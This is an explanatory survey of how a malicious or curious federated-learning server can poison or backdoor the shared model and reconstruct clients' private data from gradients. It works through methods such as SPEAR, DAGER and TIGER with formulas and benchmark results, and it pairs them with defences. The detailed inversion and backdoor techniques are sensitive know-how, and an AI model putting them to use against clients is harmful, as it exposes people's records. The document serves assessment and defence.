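# Malicious servers in federated learning: model poisoning, backdoors and reading client data from gradients

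## What the server in federated learning sees and controls

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate holders keep to themselves. The holders, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends the clients the current model, each client trains it on its own data, and the server combines the results into the next version. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced and named the method. Each client keeps its raw data and sends the server only an update, a list of numbers that describes how the client's data would change the model. McMahan and colleagues expected an update to contain much less information than the data behind it, but wrote that the method still requires some trust in the server. How much trust it requires depends on what the server can see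 and change.

Federated learning is in everyday use. Daly, Xiao and colleagues report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) that Google has used it on Android phones for next-word prediction, emoji suggestions, text selection and suggested replies, and that Apple has used it for the QuickType keyboard and for speech recognition in Siri. Google now also trains keyboard models on a newer system, in which phones upload encrypted training data to protected hardware. Hospitals have used federated learning to train models jointly on their medical records, and banks have used it to build fraud detectors. The European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) gives the example of brain tumours, for which no single location had enough samples to train a system.

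*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls training on phones "cross-device" and training among organisations "cross-silo". A cross-device system may include up to ten billion devices, and each will probably take part only once in a given training task. A cross-silo system typically has 2 to 100 clients, which may take part in every round, so its server has far more chances to observe each one.

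### One round of training

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and w stands for all of them together. A small network that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits had 199,210 parameters. The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are on a set of data, and training searches for values of w that make the loss small.

Suppose client k holds nₖ examples, and write Fₖ(w) for the average loss on those examples. The loss over all clients is then a weighted average:

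f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Fₖ(w)

Here n is the total number of examples, and Σₖ is the sum over the clients. The gradient of the client's loss, ∇Fₖ(w), contains one number per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A small step in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

Avent and colleagues describe a typical round in five steps:

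1. The server picks some clients from those available. A phone might report as available only when it is idle, plugged in and on wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current model and a training program from the server.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data, which produces an update.
4. The server collects the updates, or only their sum if the system uses secure aggregation, a form of cryptography that hides the single updates. It may drop clients that are too slow.
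5. The server changes the shared model according to the combined update.

Then the next round begins. On phones, a round usually involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and a model needs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

### FedSGD and FedAvg

What exactly arrives at the server depends on the protocol. McMahan and colleagues described two, and most later work uses one or the other.

In FedSGD, short for federated stochastic gradient descent, each chosen client computes one gradient over all its data at the current model wₜ and sends it in. The server averages the gradients and takes one step:

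gₖ = ∇Fₖ(wₜ)

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · Σₖ (nₖ / n) · gₖ

When the server picks only some of the clients, the sum runs over those clients and n counts only their examples.

FedAvg, or federated averaging, gives the client more work so that fewer rounds are necessary. The client copies wₜ, splits its data into batches of size B and takes a gradient step on each batch in turn. It goes through the whole of its data E times, which makes about E · nₖ / B steps. Call the model that it ends up with vₖ. The server averages these models:

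wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · vₖ

The server sent wₜ to the client, so it can compute the client's total change, vₖ − wₜ. This change equals −η times the sum of the gradients the client computed. If the client takes a single step on all its data, the sum has one term and FedAvg becomes FedSGD.

A model with one parameter shows the difference between FedSGD and FedAvg. The model predicts y as w times x, and the loss is half the squared error. The server sends out w = 1, and the learning rate η is 0.1. Client A holds a single record, x = 2 and y = 6. The model predicts 2, which is 4 too low, so the gradient is −4 × 2 = −8. Client B holds x = 1 and y = 3, and its gradient is −2. Under FedSGD, the server receives −8 and −2, averages them to −5 and moves w from 1 to 1.5. Under FedAvg with two local steps, client A moves w to 1.8 and then to 2.28, while client B moves it to 1.2 and then to 1.38. The server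 receives 2.28 and 1.38 and averages them to 1.83, which is closer to the correct value of 3. The server can see that client A's data moved the parameter by 1.28 in total, but it doesn't receive the separate steps of 0.8 and 0.48.

Under FedSGD, a server trying to reconstruct a client's data from its update knows the exact model at which the client computed the gradient. Under FedAvg, the update sums gradients from several local steps, and the server knows only the model used for the first step, because the later models stay on the client. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *SoK*, a survey and test of these attacks, that reconstruction becomes much harder as the number of local steps grows.

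### The server's powers

In Britain, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) lists risks that an organisation should assess before using the method. They include an attacker observing gradients, tracking the model over time, seeing a single client's update, or manipulating the model. In a basic system, the server can do all of this without breaking into anything.

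Unless cryptography prevents it, the server sees each client's update separately. An update can reveal almost as much as the data itself. McMahan and colleagues point out in a footnote that if the model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. The European Union publication warns against assuming that the exchanged data is anonymous. In Google's earlier system, the server had direct access to what phones uploaded, which Daly and colleagues give as the reason Google added secure aggregation and noise.

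It is hard to say how many other systems hide individual updates from the server. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tabulated the features of nine industry platforms in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* and concluded that more than half do not use secure aggregation. Their table shows five platforms without it, but three of these list other cryptographic tools that might do the same job, and the other two, from Google and Microsoft, are research simulators. The table is therefore poor evidence that real deployments let the server see individual updates, and anyone judging a particular system has to ask its operator.

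The server can also keep what it receives. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store updates after use, but the basic protocol gives clients no way to confirm that the server deleted them. Even a server that sees only sums can use old rounds to estimate individual updates. Suppose one round's sum covers clients A, B and C, and the next covers only A and B. If A's and B's updates have barely changed, subtracting the second sum from the first gives a rough copy of C's update. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 attack that does this on a larger scale. The attacker treats the sums from many rounds as the product of two unknown tables, one of who took part when and one of the individual updates, and uses records of how often each client took part to work out both. The risk is greater for a hospital that joins every round than for a phone that joins once.

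The server also chooses which clients take part in each round. Phones can communicate only with the server, so they can't easily find out who else is in their round. Avent and colleagues point out that the server could abuse this by simulating many fake devices, known as Sybil clients, or by favouring real devices that an attacker has already compromised. If every client in a round except one is fake, the server knows all the other updates and can subtract them from the sum to get the real one.

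The training program that clients download normally sets the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. A server could choose values that make it easy to read client data from the updates, such as a single step on a small batch. The protocol allows this because it leaves these choices to the server. Du and colleagues treat knowledge of such settings as a strong assumption, saying that the server typically lacks it. That fits a hospital that runs its own training code, but not the phone systems that Avent and colleagues describe, where the server supplies the program.

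The server also chooses the model parameters w at which each client computes its gradient, so it can influence what the gradient reveals. Most of the malicious-server attacks in Shi and colleagues' survey alter the model or its parameters to make one record stand out from the rest of the batch. Researchers disagree about how much the server can be assumed to alter. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), another survey, includes changes to the parameters, architecture and training process. *No More Guessing* (2026) assumes a weaker server that can change the parameters but cannot add layers or rewire them, and clients that use the parameters they receive without checking them. The weaker assumption is sensible when the client's own software fixes the architecture, but if the client downloads the whole training program, a malicious server could plausibly change the architecture too.

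The server can also send different models to different clients, and Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 attack that relies on this. If every client except the target receives a model whose gradients are zero, the sum of all the updates is just the target's update, so hiding individual updates from the server no longer protects the target. A client that sees only its own copy of the model cannot tell that others received different ones.

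Finally, the server holds the finished model and can decide what to release. It could add hidden behaviour or release a different model from the one the clients trained. Avent and colleagues describe quality checks and a staged rollout before a model reaches users, but the application's owner runs those checks, and they offer clients little protection if the owner also controls the server. Even an honestly trained model can leak training data, and encrypting the updates does not prevent this. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), from a British government body working with the US standards institute NIST, separates attacks on updates from attacks on the finished model, and gives examples of images and text that researchers extracted from finished models alone.

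### Why a malicious client can do less

Much of the research on model poisoning, where an attacker makes the shared model fail or misbehave, is about clients. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020), an early survey, has a table that assigns poisoning to participants and not to the server. The server can also poison the model, simply by writing new parameters, so the table is wrong about who can do it, though it may fairly describe what researchers were studying at the time.

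A client can influence the global model only through its update, which the server averages with all the others. If 100 clients have equal amounts of data, each client's update counts for 1% of the average. A client can exaggerate its update to compensate, but a server that sees individual updates may detect this. The client also sees only the models from the rounds it joins, and it doesn't see the other clients' updates.

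A malicious client must also wait for the server to pick it. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a server picks 10% of its clients at random in each round, the chance that it picks a particular client in five given rounds in a row is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If the server picks ten clients from a pool of 100, an attacker would need to control at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a given round. When Chen and colleagues repeated known client attacks under more realistic conditions, several attacks either stopped working well or clearly damaged the model's ordinary performance.

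These results are encouraging about clients but hardly apply to servers. A malicious server takes part in every round, and it can change the model without having its changes averaged with clients' updates. The usual defences against malicious clients do not restrain it either. Robust aggregation, for example, limits the influence of suspicious updates when the server combines them, but a malicious server can skip it.

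### Two types of server

An honest-but-curious server, also called semi-honest, follows the protocol but analyses everything it receives. A malicious server departs from the protocol. In Avent and colleagues' definitions, both can inspect every message clients send to the server in every round, but only the malicious server can tamper with training.

Both honest-but-curious and malicious servers can see and keep updates. Only a malicious server can create fake clients, alter the model or send different models to different clients. Training settings are harder to classify, because a server that picks unusually revealing settings may still be following every rule of the protocol. For an assessment, it seems safer to assume that even an honest-but-curious server can choose the settings freely.

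A server could also be honest-but-curious most of the time and occasionally deviate from the protocol. *Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator* (2023) takes this model from an earlier system called Orchard. The model matters because some attacks need only one round, and a server that deviated once in a thousand rounds would pass most spot checks.

Du and colleagues doubt that malicious servers deserve so much attention, because they think clients could easily detect the altered models and an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would therefore avoid them. This argument holds only if someone inspects the models, and the threat model in *No More Guessing* assumes that no one does. According to Daly and colleagues, device owners in Google's earlier system could, with substantial effort, inspect the software on their own phones, but they could not verify what ran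 on the server. Unless an operator can identify a check that clients actually perform on the models they receive, it is safer to assume that a malicious server would go undetected, at least for a while.

### Who could misuse the server

Avent and colleagues define the attacker as anyone with root access to the server, meaning full administrative control, "either by design or by compromising the device".

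The operator has this control by design. An insider, such as an administrator, may have all of it or only part. An insider who can read stored updates but cannot change the training code can do only what an honest-but-curious server can. An intruder gets whatever access the compromised account has. How long the operator keeps updates also makes a large difference, because an intruder cannot steal updates that have already been deleted.

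Avent and colleagues' table of attackers does not separately list a party that compels the operator, such as a court or a security agency. Such a party could demand the stored updates and, where the law allowed, might also order the operator to send one client a specially altered model. The operator's good intentions would not protect clients, but a technical limit on what the operator can see would still help, because it could not hand over data it never had.

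### Known cases

A web search and a news search, neither exhaustive, found no documented case of a federated-learning server abusing its position against its clients. The closest result was *All You Need Is Matplotlib* (2022), a post on CleverHans, a blog about machine-learning security, which remarks that earlier work had shown it possible to introduce manipulated participants into a real system. Such a Sybil attack is therefore more than theoretical, but the post is not evidence that any operator has used one to spy on clients.

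The lack of cases is only weak evidence that servers have behaved well. A server that quietly analyses the updates it receives leaves nothing for a client to find, and a client that never checks its model would probably miss an active attack too. An assessment therefore has to start from what the server is able to do:

| Power of the server | Type of server | Harm it allows | Test or protection |
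|---|---|---|---|
| Sees each client's update | Either | Rebuilding training records, or detecting that a record was present | Try to rebuild data from updates made with the system's real settings; use secure aggregation, or noise that the client adds |
| Keeps updates from past rounds | Either | Separating one client's update from the sums, or following a client over time | Run attacks on a series of rounds as well as on one; use differential privacy (a noise-based guarantee) that covers all rounds together |
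| Picks the clients | Malicious, if it adds fake ones | Surrounding one real client with fakes and reading its update from the sum | Find out who can verify that clients are real; have each client add enough noise to protect itself alone |
| Sets the training settings | Either | Making updates easier to turn back into data | Let the client's software enforce a minimum batch size and number of local steps |
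| Writes the model that clients receive | Malicious | Making chosen records stand out in the gradient, or ruining or backdooring the model | Check the received model before training on it |
| Sends different clients different models | Malicious | Singling out one client even under secure aggregation | Let clients compare fingerprints of their models, or check them against a public log |
| Releases the final model | Either for leaks, malicious for tampering | Exposing training data to whoever obtains the model, or shipping a backdoor | Test the final model for memorised records and hidden behaviour; train with differential privacy; require proof of which code produced the model |

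## Working out what one client's update reveals

If a client trains on a single record under FedSGD, and the model starts with a common type of layer, the server can recover the record from the client's gradient with one division. Clients usually train on several records at once, which mixes the records together, and most research on gradient inversion is about separating them. An honest-but-curious server, not just a malicious one, can do all this with the updates it receives anyway.

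### The exact leak

A neural network is a stack of layers. In a fully connected layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and then adds one more number, its bias. For an input x, neuron j computes

zⱼ = wⱼ · x + bⱼ

where wⱼ is the neuron's list of weights and bⱼ is its bias. Write δⱼ for the rate at which the loss changes as zⱼ rises. A small increase in the bias raises zⱼ by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is δⱼ. A small increase in one weight raises zⱼ in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies, so the gradient for the weights is δⱼ times x. The client sends both gradients, and the server divides one by the other:

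(δⱼ · x) / δⱼ = x

This works whatever the later layers look like, as long as δⱼ isn't zero.

Suppose the client trains on one record, x₁ = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), and the neuron's bias gradient is −0.5. The weight gradient is then (−0.1, −0.45, −0.2). Dividing each number by −0.5 gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), which is the record.

Now the client adds a second record, x₂ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.6), with a bias gradient of −0.3. Its weight gradient is (−0.24, −0.03, −0.18). The server receives only the totals, which are (−0.34, −0.48, −0.38) for the weights and −0.8 for the bias. (If the client sends averages, both totals halve and the ratio stays the same.) The division now gives (0.425, 0.6, 0.475), a blend of 62.5% of x₁ and 37.5% of x₂, because their bias gradients of −0.5 and −0.3 make up those shares of the −0.8 total.

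Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, derive the general rule. For a batch of any size, the ratio at neuron j is

uⱼ = Σᵢ αⱼᵢ · xᵢ, where αⱼᵢ = δⱼᵢ / Σₖ δⱼₖ

Here δⱼᵢ is record i's contribution to the neuron's bias gradient. The shares αⱼᵢ always add up to 1, but some can be negative. If the bias gradient of x₂ were +0.3 instead of −0.3, the ratio would be 2.5 · x₁ − 1.5 · x₂ = (−0.7, 2.1, 0.1), which could not be the brightness values of three pixels.

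This blending is the main obstacle to rebuilding a batch. The server can overcome it because each neuron blends the same records in different proportions, so a layer with 1,000 neurons gives the server up to 1,000 different blends.

The division returns the layer's input, which is the client's data only if the layer comes first. Many image networks start with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and have fully connected layers only near the end. In these networks, the division gives the server a processed description of the picture, and the server still has to find a picture that fits it.

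### Removing one record at a time

Many networks pass each zⱼ through the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a record that makes zⱼ negative contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch makes zⱼ positive, the ratio is an exact copy of that record, however large the batch is.

A malicious server can alter the model to make this happen more often, but an honest-but-curious server has to rely on chance and is also limited by geometry. Each neuron divides the space of possible records with a flat boundary, and the server gets a clean copy of a record only when that record is alone on the positive side. A record surrounded by others can never be alone on one side of a flat boundary.

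*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) gets past this limit by subtraction. Once the server has one record and its label, it can compute that record's share of the gradient at every neuron and subtract it. In the example above, suppose the server has found x₁ through some other neuron. It subtracts (−0.1, −0.45, −0.2) and −0.5 from the totals, which leaves (−0.24, −0.03, −0.18) and −0.3, and divides the first by the second to get x₂. Each subtraction can leave some neuron with only one unrecovered record contributing to its gradient, so the process can continue until the server has recovered every record. Before subtracting, the server checks that a candidate is a real record by testing whether some label would explain the bias gradients.

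With an honestly trained network and a single FedSGD round, this attack recovered 94–100% of the pictures in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and all 64 records in a batch of tabular data. The network has to start with a fully connected layer followed by ReLU, which is unusual for image classifiers, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence about a typical system for medical scans. The tabular result seems more worrying, since networks for bank or patient records often do start with a fully connected layer.

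### Reading the labels

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities. With the usual loss, cross-entropy, the gradient for class k's score is

pₖ − 1 if k is the correct class, and pₖ if it is not

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, only the correct class has a negative gradient. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the third is correct, the gradients are 0.2, 0.7 and −0.9. The last layer's bias gradients are these same numbers, so the server can read off the label of a single record by looking for the minus sign. A 2020 method called iDLG was the first to use this.

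For a batch of B records, the server can count how many belong to each class. If p̄ₖ is the average probability of class k over the batch and gₖ is the bias gradient, then

number of records in class k = B · (p̄ₖ − gₖ)

With 10 records, an average probability of 0.3 and a gradient of −0.2, the count is 10 × 0.5 = 5. The server doesn't know the average probability p̄ₖ, which depends on the client's data. Geng and colleagues (2021) estimated it by running random inputs through the model, and used the last layer's weight gradients instead of its bias gradients.

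In *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022), Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues tested this on clients with 50 images each. When clients took 10 local steps, the method got 3 or 4 labels wrong on average. At 100 steps it got 9 wrong on handwritten characters and 12 on small photographs, because the model changes during local training and the estimates go out of date. Dimitrov and colleagues cut the errors at 100 steps to about 5 by estimating the probabilities at both the starting model and the model the client returned, and interpolating between them.

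Label counts can be sensitive in themselves. If the classes are diagnoses, the counts show how many of a hospital's patients in the batch had each disease. Knowing the labels also makes it easier for the server to rebuild the inputs, because it has less to search for.

### Searching for data that fits the gradient

When no neuron isolates a record, the server can search for data that would have produced the gradient it received. It starts with random dummy data, computes the gradient of that data on the model it sent out, and measures how far this is from the real gradient. Then it adjusts the dummy data to reduce the distance and repeats the process many times. Written as a formula, the server looks for the inputs x and labels y that minimise

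D(∇ℓ(w; x, y), g) + λ · R(x)

Here g is the gradient from the client, w is the model, ℓ is the loss and D is a measure of distance. R penalizes data that looks unnatural, and λ is the weight of that penalty.

The penalty matters because a matching gradient doesn't prove that the data is right. In the one-parameter model from the previous section, client A's record was x = 2, y = 6, and its gradient was −8. The records x = 1, y = 9 and x = 4, y = 6 give the same gradient. A real network has many more parameters, which narrows the possibilities much further, but a larger batch adds unknowns without adding any numbers to the gradient. The search can also get stuck at a poor answer, so attackers often run it from several random starting points.

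Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this approach in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). They used the ordinary straight-line distance between gradients and searched for inputs and labels together. Geiping and colleagues (2020) replaced the distance with one that compares only the directions of the two gradients:

D(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

They also added a total variation penalty, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, because natural photographs are mostly smooth. Yin and colleagues (2021) extended the attack to larger pictures and batches by using batch normalisation layers. These layers store the average and spread of the values that pass through them in training, so the server can penalise dummy pictures that produce different statistics. This doesn't work on models without such layers.

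The 2020 method gets much worse as batches grow. Bouros and Liavas ran it on a small fully connected network with CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. They scored the results with LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look, with 0 meaning identical. The average score rose from 0.21 for batches of 16 to 0.48 for 64 and 0.60 for 256.

### Generative priors

A smoothness penalty rules out noise, but it knows nothing about faces or X-rays. A stronger approach uses a generator, a network that someone has already trained to turn a short list of numbers, the latent code, into a realistic picture. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), which is about attacks on image models that clients fine-tune, sets out the idea. If G is the generator and c is the code, the server searches for the code that minimises

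D(∇ℓ(w; G(c), y), g)

and takes G(c) as its reconstruction. A colour picture 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers, and the code is typically much shorter, so there is far less to search through.

The server needs a generator trained on data similar to the client's. It could plausibly have one for faces, but is less likely to have one for a rare type of scan. GIFD, a 2023 method, relaxes this requirement by also adjusting values inside the generator, but Bouros and Liavas point out that it still needs a generator suited to the subject.

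Generators also make results harder to judge, because their output tends to look realistic even when it is wrong. A convincing face is not evidence that the client had a picture of that person, so anyone testing a system with a generative attack should compare the output with the true records.

### Exact methods for whole batches

*SPEAR* (2024) was the first method to rebuild whole batches of more than one record exactly without altering the model. It treats the blends at all the neurons as one problem. Put the b records side by side as the columns of a matrix X, with n rows for the n inputs. Put the δ values in a matrix Δ, with one row for each of the layer's m neurons and one column per record. The layer's weight gradient is then the product

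G = Δ · Xᵀ

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. If b is smaller than both n and m, this large table of numbers has a simple structure: all its rows are mixtures of just b underlying rows, the records. In mathematical terms, its rank is at most b. Without noise, the server can usually work out the batch size just by computing the rank.

Standard algebra splits G into two thin matrices, G = L · R, but there are infinitely many ways to do this. The correct one differs from the server's by an unknown b × b matrix Q:

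Δ = L · Q and Xᵀ = Q⁻¹ · R

For 20 CIFAR-10 pictures, the server now has to find 400 numbers instead of 61,440 pixel values.

The server can find Q because ReLU sets about half the entries of Δ to zero in an untrained network. If q is a correct column of Q, then L · q is a column of Δ and about half of it is zero, whereas a wrong q gives hardly any zeros. *SPEAR* picks b − 1 rows of L at random, finds the q that gives zero on all of them, and keeps it if many other entries of L · q are also zero. The bias gradient then fixes the scale of each column. The server can check the final answer by computing its gradient and comparing it with the one the client sent.

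A guess succeeds only if some record was inactive at all b − 1 chosen neurons. This happens about once in 26,000 guesses for 20 records, and would happen about once in 3 × 10¹⁷ guesses for 65. *SPEAR* rebuilt ImageNet batches of up to about 25 images in around a minute each, on fully connected networks with up to 2,000 neurons per layer.

*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random guessing with a search. It looks for a q of length 1 that makes the sum of the absolute values in L · q as small as possible, which favours columns with many zeros. This comes from dictionary learning, a branch of mathematics about explaining data as combinations of a few hidden parts. On CIFAR-10, with 100 batches in each setting, it rebuilt these shares of batches almost perfectly:

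| Neurons per layer | Batch size | Batches rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

Wider layers leak larger batches, so a batch size that protects clients with one model may not protect them with a bigger one. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi say their subtraction method beats *SPEAR++*, whose limit they put at about 65 records per batch for a layer of 1,000 neurons. The table shows *SPEAR++* having some success with batches of 100, and its results are for complete batches while theirs are for single records, so the gap between the two methods is probably smaller than it looks.

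Both SPEAR methods require the batch to be no larger than either the number of inputs or the number of neurons. Pictures easily meet this condition, because even a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs. A table with 20 columns meets it only for batches of up to 20 rows. The methods also depend on the zeros that ReLU produces, so they don't carry over directly to networks that use other activation functions.

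### Using the blends to narrow the search

In November 2026, Bouros and Liavas combined the algebra with the older search, so that the method no longer depends on ReLU. Because the shares in each blend add up to 1, all the ratios lie on a flat surface that passes through the records. This surface is a line for two records, a plane for three, and so on. In the example above, both ratios, (0.425, 0.6, 0.475) and (−0.7, 2.1, 0.1), lie on the line through x₁ and x₂. The server can work out the surface from the ratios and then only has to search it for the records.

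They call this the affine version. An older linear version ignores that the shares add up to 1, so its surface has one more dimension. In either version, the server can apply the constraint strictly, by searching only on the surface, or softly, by penalising dummy data for being far from it. For 16 CIFAR-10 pictures, the strict affine search has 240 unknowns instead of 49,152.

They mainly compared their method with the Cocktail Party Attack (2023), which treats the blends like recordings of several people talking at once and tries to separate the voices. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 64, the soft affine version had an average LPIPS of 0.21, against 0.29 for the Cocktail Party Attack and 0.48 for the 2020 search. With batches of 256, all three scored close to 0.6, so none worked well. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of slightly larger photographs, the soft affine version scored 0.09 for batches of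 128 when the network used LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that doesn't turn negative numbers into zero. With ordinary ReLU, it scored 0.66 and the Cocktail Party Attack scored 0.28. Ten or fewer neurons were active in the second layer, too few to work out the surface there.

The server doesn't need to know the exact batch size. When it assumed 32 records instead of the true 16, the soft affine score on CIFAR-10 improved from 0.16 to 0.03, because the extra places made it less likely that duplicates would leave no room for a real record. That score counts only the best 16 results, so an attacker would have to recognise and discard the bad ones to match it.

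Knowing the labels made a large difference on VGG-16, a convolutional network, where the attacks recovered the inputs to the first fully connected layer rather than pictures. For batches of 128, the strict linear version recovered inputs with a similarity to the true ones of 0.98 with known labels and 0.68 without them (1 is perfect). The Cocktail Party Attack, which doesn't use labels, scored 0.93. All these figures are averages over only five batches, so small differences between methods mean little.

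### Why text is different

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each one by a list of numbers called its embedding. This makes searching harder, because a slightly wrong embedding may not correspond to any token. But the fixed vocabulary also helps the server, which can test every token in it.

*DAGER* (2024) does this for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One part of a transformer layer multiplies the matrix of token representations, Z, by a weight matrix W to get Q = Z · W. The gradient for W is

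∂L/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

This has the same form as the gradient of a fully connected layer. If the batch contains fewer tokens in total than each representation has numbers, the gradient normally reveals the exact space that the true representations span, meaning all the vectors that can be made by combining them. A token from the client's text must lie in this space, and a wrong token almost certainly doesn't. If x₁ and x₂ from the example were the embeddings of two tokens, the space would be a plane, and the server could rule out a token with the embedding (1, 0, 0) because it is not on that plane.

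That test finds the tokens but not the complete sentences. To recover the sentences, the server uses the second layer, where each token's representation also depends on the tokens around it. In a decoder, the type of model that generates text, each representation depends only on that token and those before it, so the server can build a sentence from left to right and test each new token. In an encoder, which reads the whole text at once, every token affects every other, so the server has to test complete sequences, and the number of combinations grows very fast.

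Small errors in the gradient can push a true token outside the calculated space, so a yes-or-no test would reject it. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the embeddings until the representations in several layers are as close as possible to the spaces that the gradients reveal, then picks the nearest tokens. For encoders, it also requires the recovered text to account for the whole space, because otherwise several sequences tend to become copies of the same one.

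They tested decoders on Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, using 16-token passages from Wikipedia articles. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many tokens the recovered and true texts share, with 100 as a perfect result:

| Passages in the batch | Condition | DAGER | TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact gradient | 93.7 | 98.8 |
| 8 | Exact gradient | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| 1 | Noise of 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 |
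| 8 | Noise of 0.00001 | 0 | 83.9 |
| 1 | Noise of 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 |
| 8 | Noise of 0.001 | 0 | 19.4 |

Noise levels here are the standard deviation of the random number added to each entry of the gradient. In a separate test, noise of up to about 0.01 hardly affected what the model learned, so a client could add enough to stop *DAGER* with little effect on training and still leak text to TIGER. Storing the gradients in a less precise number format also reduced *DAGER*'s score to zero, while TIGER's score for four passages fell only from 99.1 to 94.5. The comparison may somewhat understate how well *DAGER* can perform, because Kalikman and colleagues kept its original cut-off for the first test, and a looser one might have tolerated some of the noise.

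On an encoder with 300 million parameters, TIGER scored 90.8 for one 16-token passage and 60.3 for sixteen such passages. LAMP, a 2022 attack that searches using a language model, scored 9.8 and 23.3. TIGER often got the order of the tokens wrong in longer passages. For a single 256-token passage, it scored 64.5 for the tokens but only 26.5 on a measure that takes order into account. Even a jumbled list of most of the words in a private message could reveal what it was about.

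TIGER assumes the server knows the number of passages and the length of each. Like *DAGER*, it fails as the total number of tokens approaches the length of each representation, because the space then rules nothing out. Long documents in large batches are therefore much safer from these two attacks than short messages in small batches.

### Attacks on FedAvg

Everything so far assumes FedSGD. Under FedAvg, the server doesn't see the client's intermediate models. The client also usually shuffles its data before each pass, so the server doesn't know which records went into which step.

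*Approximate and Weighted Data Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning* (Song, Wang and Zuazua, 2023) works out when a server that knows the training settings can replay a client's local training exactly on dummy data. If the client uses all its data in every step, there is nothing to shuffle, and the server can replay any number of steps. If the client splits its data into batches but goes through them only once, the server can still replay the training using its own split of the dummy data. Only several passes over several batches prevent an exact replay, because each pass uses a new split that the server can't see.

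Dimitrov and colleagues attack this harder case by approximately simulating the client's training. The server runs all of the local training on dummy data with one fixed split, compares the resulting update with the real one, and adjusts the dummy data to bring the two closer. It keeps a separate set of dummy pictures for each pass. Since the client used the same pictures in every pass, the attack summarises each set in a way that ignores order, such as by taking the average picture, and penalises differences between the summaries. At the end, it matches up the pictures from different passes and averages each matched group.

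They tested this on clients with 50 pictures each, from FEMNIST (handwritten digits and letters) and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs). The table gives the share of pictures rebuilt to a set standard when the server also had to estimate the labels. The figures in brackets are for an older method that treats the whole update as a single gradient.

| Passes over the data | Batch size | Local steps | FEMNIST | CIFAR-100 |
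|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 37% (36%) | 5% (5%) |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 52% (13%) | 47% (1%) |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 55% (11%) | 54% (1%) |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 49% (7%) | 46% (1%) |
| 10 | 1 | 500 | 21% (5%) | 7% (1%) |

Du and colleagues proved that reconstruction becomes much harder with more local steps, but only some of the results in this table fit that pattern. With ten passes, smaller batches mean more steps, and the attack rebuilt fewer pictures, as expected. However, going from one pass to five made the attack more successful, especially on CIFAR-100. Dimitrov and colleagues think this is because each picture then contributes to the update several times. An operator shouldn't assume that extra passes over the same data will protect clients.

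Song and colleagues assume that the model moved in a straight line from start to end, so they divide the update equally among the passes. The server then attacks one pass instead of simulating them all. In the one-parameter example from the previous section, client A's parameter moved by 1.28 over two steps, so this method would give 0.64 for each, while the true steps were 0.8 and 0.48. The error shrinks when the learning rate is small, and they used a rate of only 0.0001.

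They used ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and ImageNet pictures, with the labels known. For 8 pictures, 8 passes and 4 batches per pass, the reconstructions reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 13.5 decibels, a measure of pixel accuracy where higher is better. The best of three earlier methods reached 11.1. For 64 pictures and 32 passes, the reconstructions reached 11.9. Dimitrov and colleagues counted a picture as rebuilt only above 19 or 20 decibels, so these are rough likenesses, though the main object may still be recognisable. The higher success rates in Dimitrov and colleagues' table come from much smaller pictures and networks. In those tests, the server attacked the networks before any training and knew the number of pictures, the batch size and the number of passes.

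## Measuring reconstruction under realistic training

An assessor can measure how much an update leaks by acting as the server. The assessor runs the real client software on records they already have, attacks the resulting update, and compares the reconstructions with the originals. Researchers who ran such tests came to opposite conclusions. Du and colleagues call reconstruction by an honest-but-curious server "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". At the same security conference, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, reported that their attack, FedLeak, reconstructs client data well even under realistic conditions. They disagree partly because of the settings they chose and how they scored the results.

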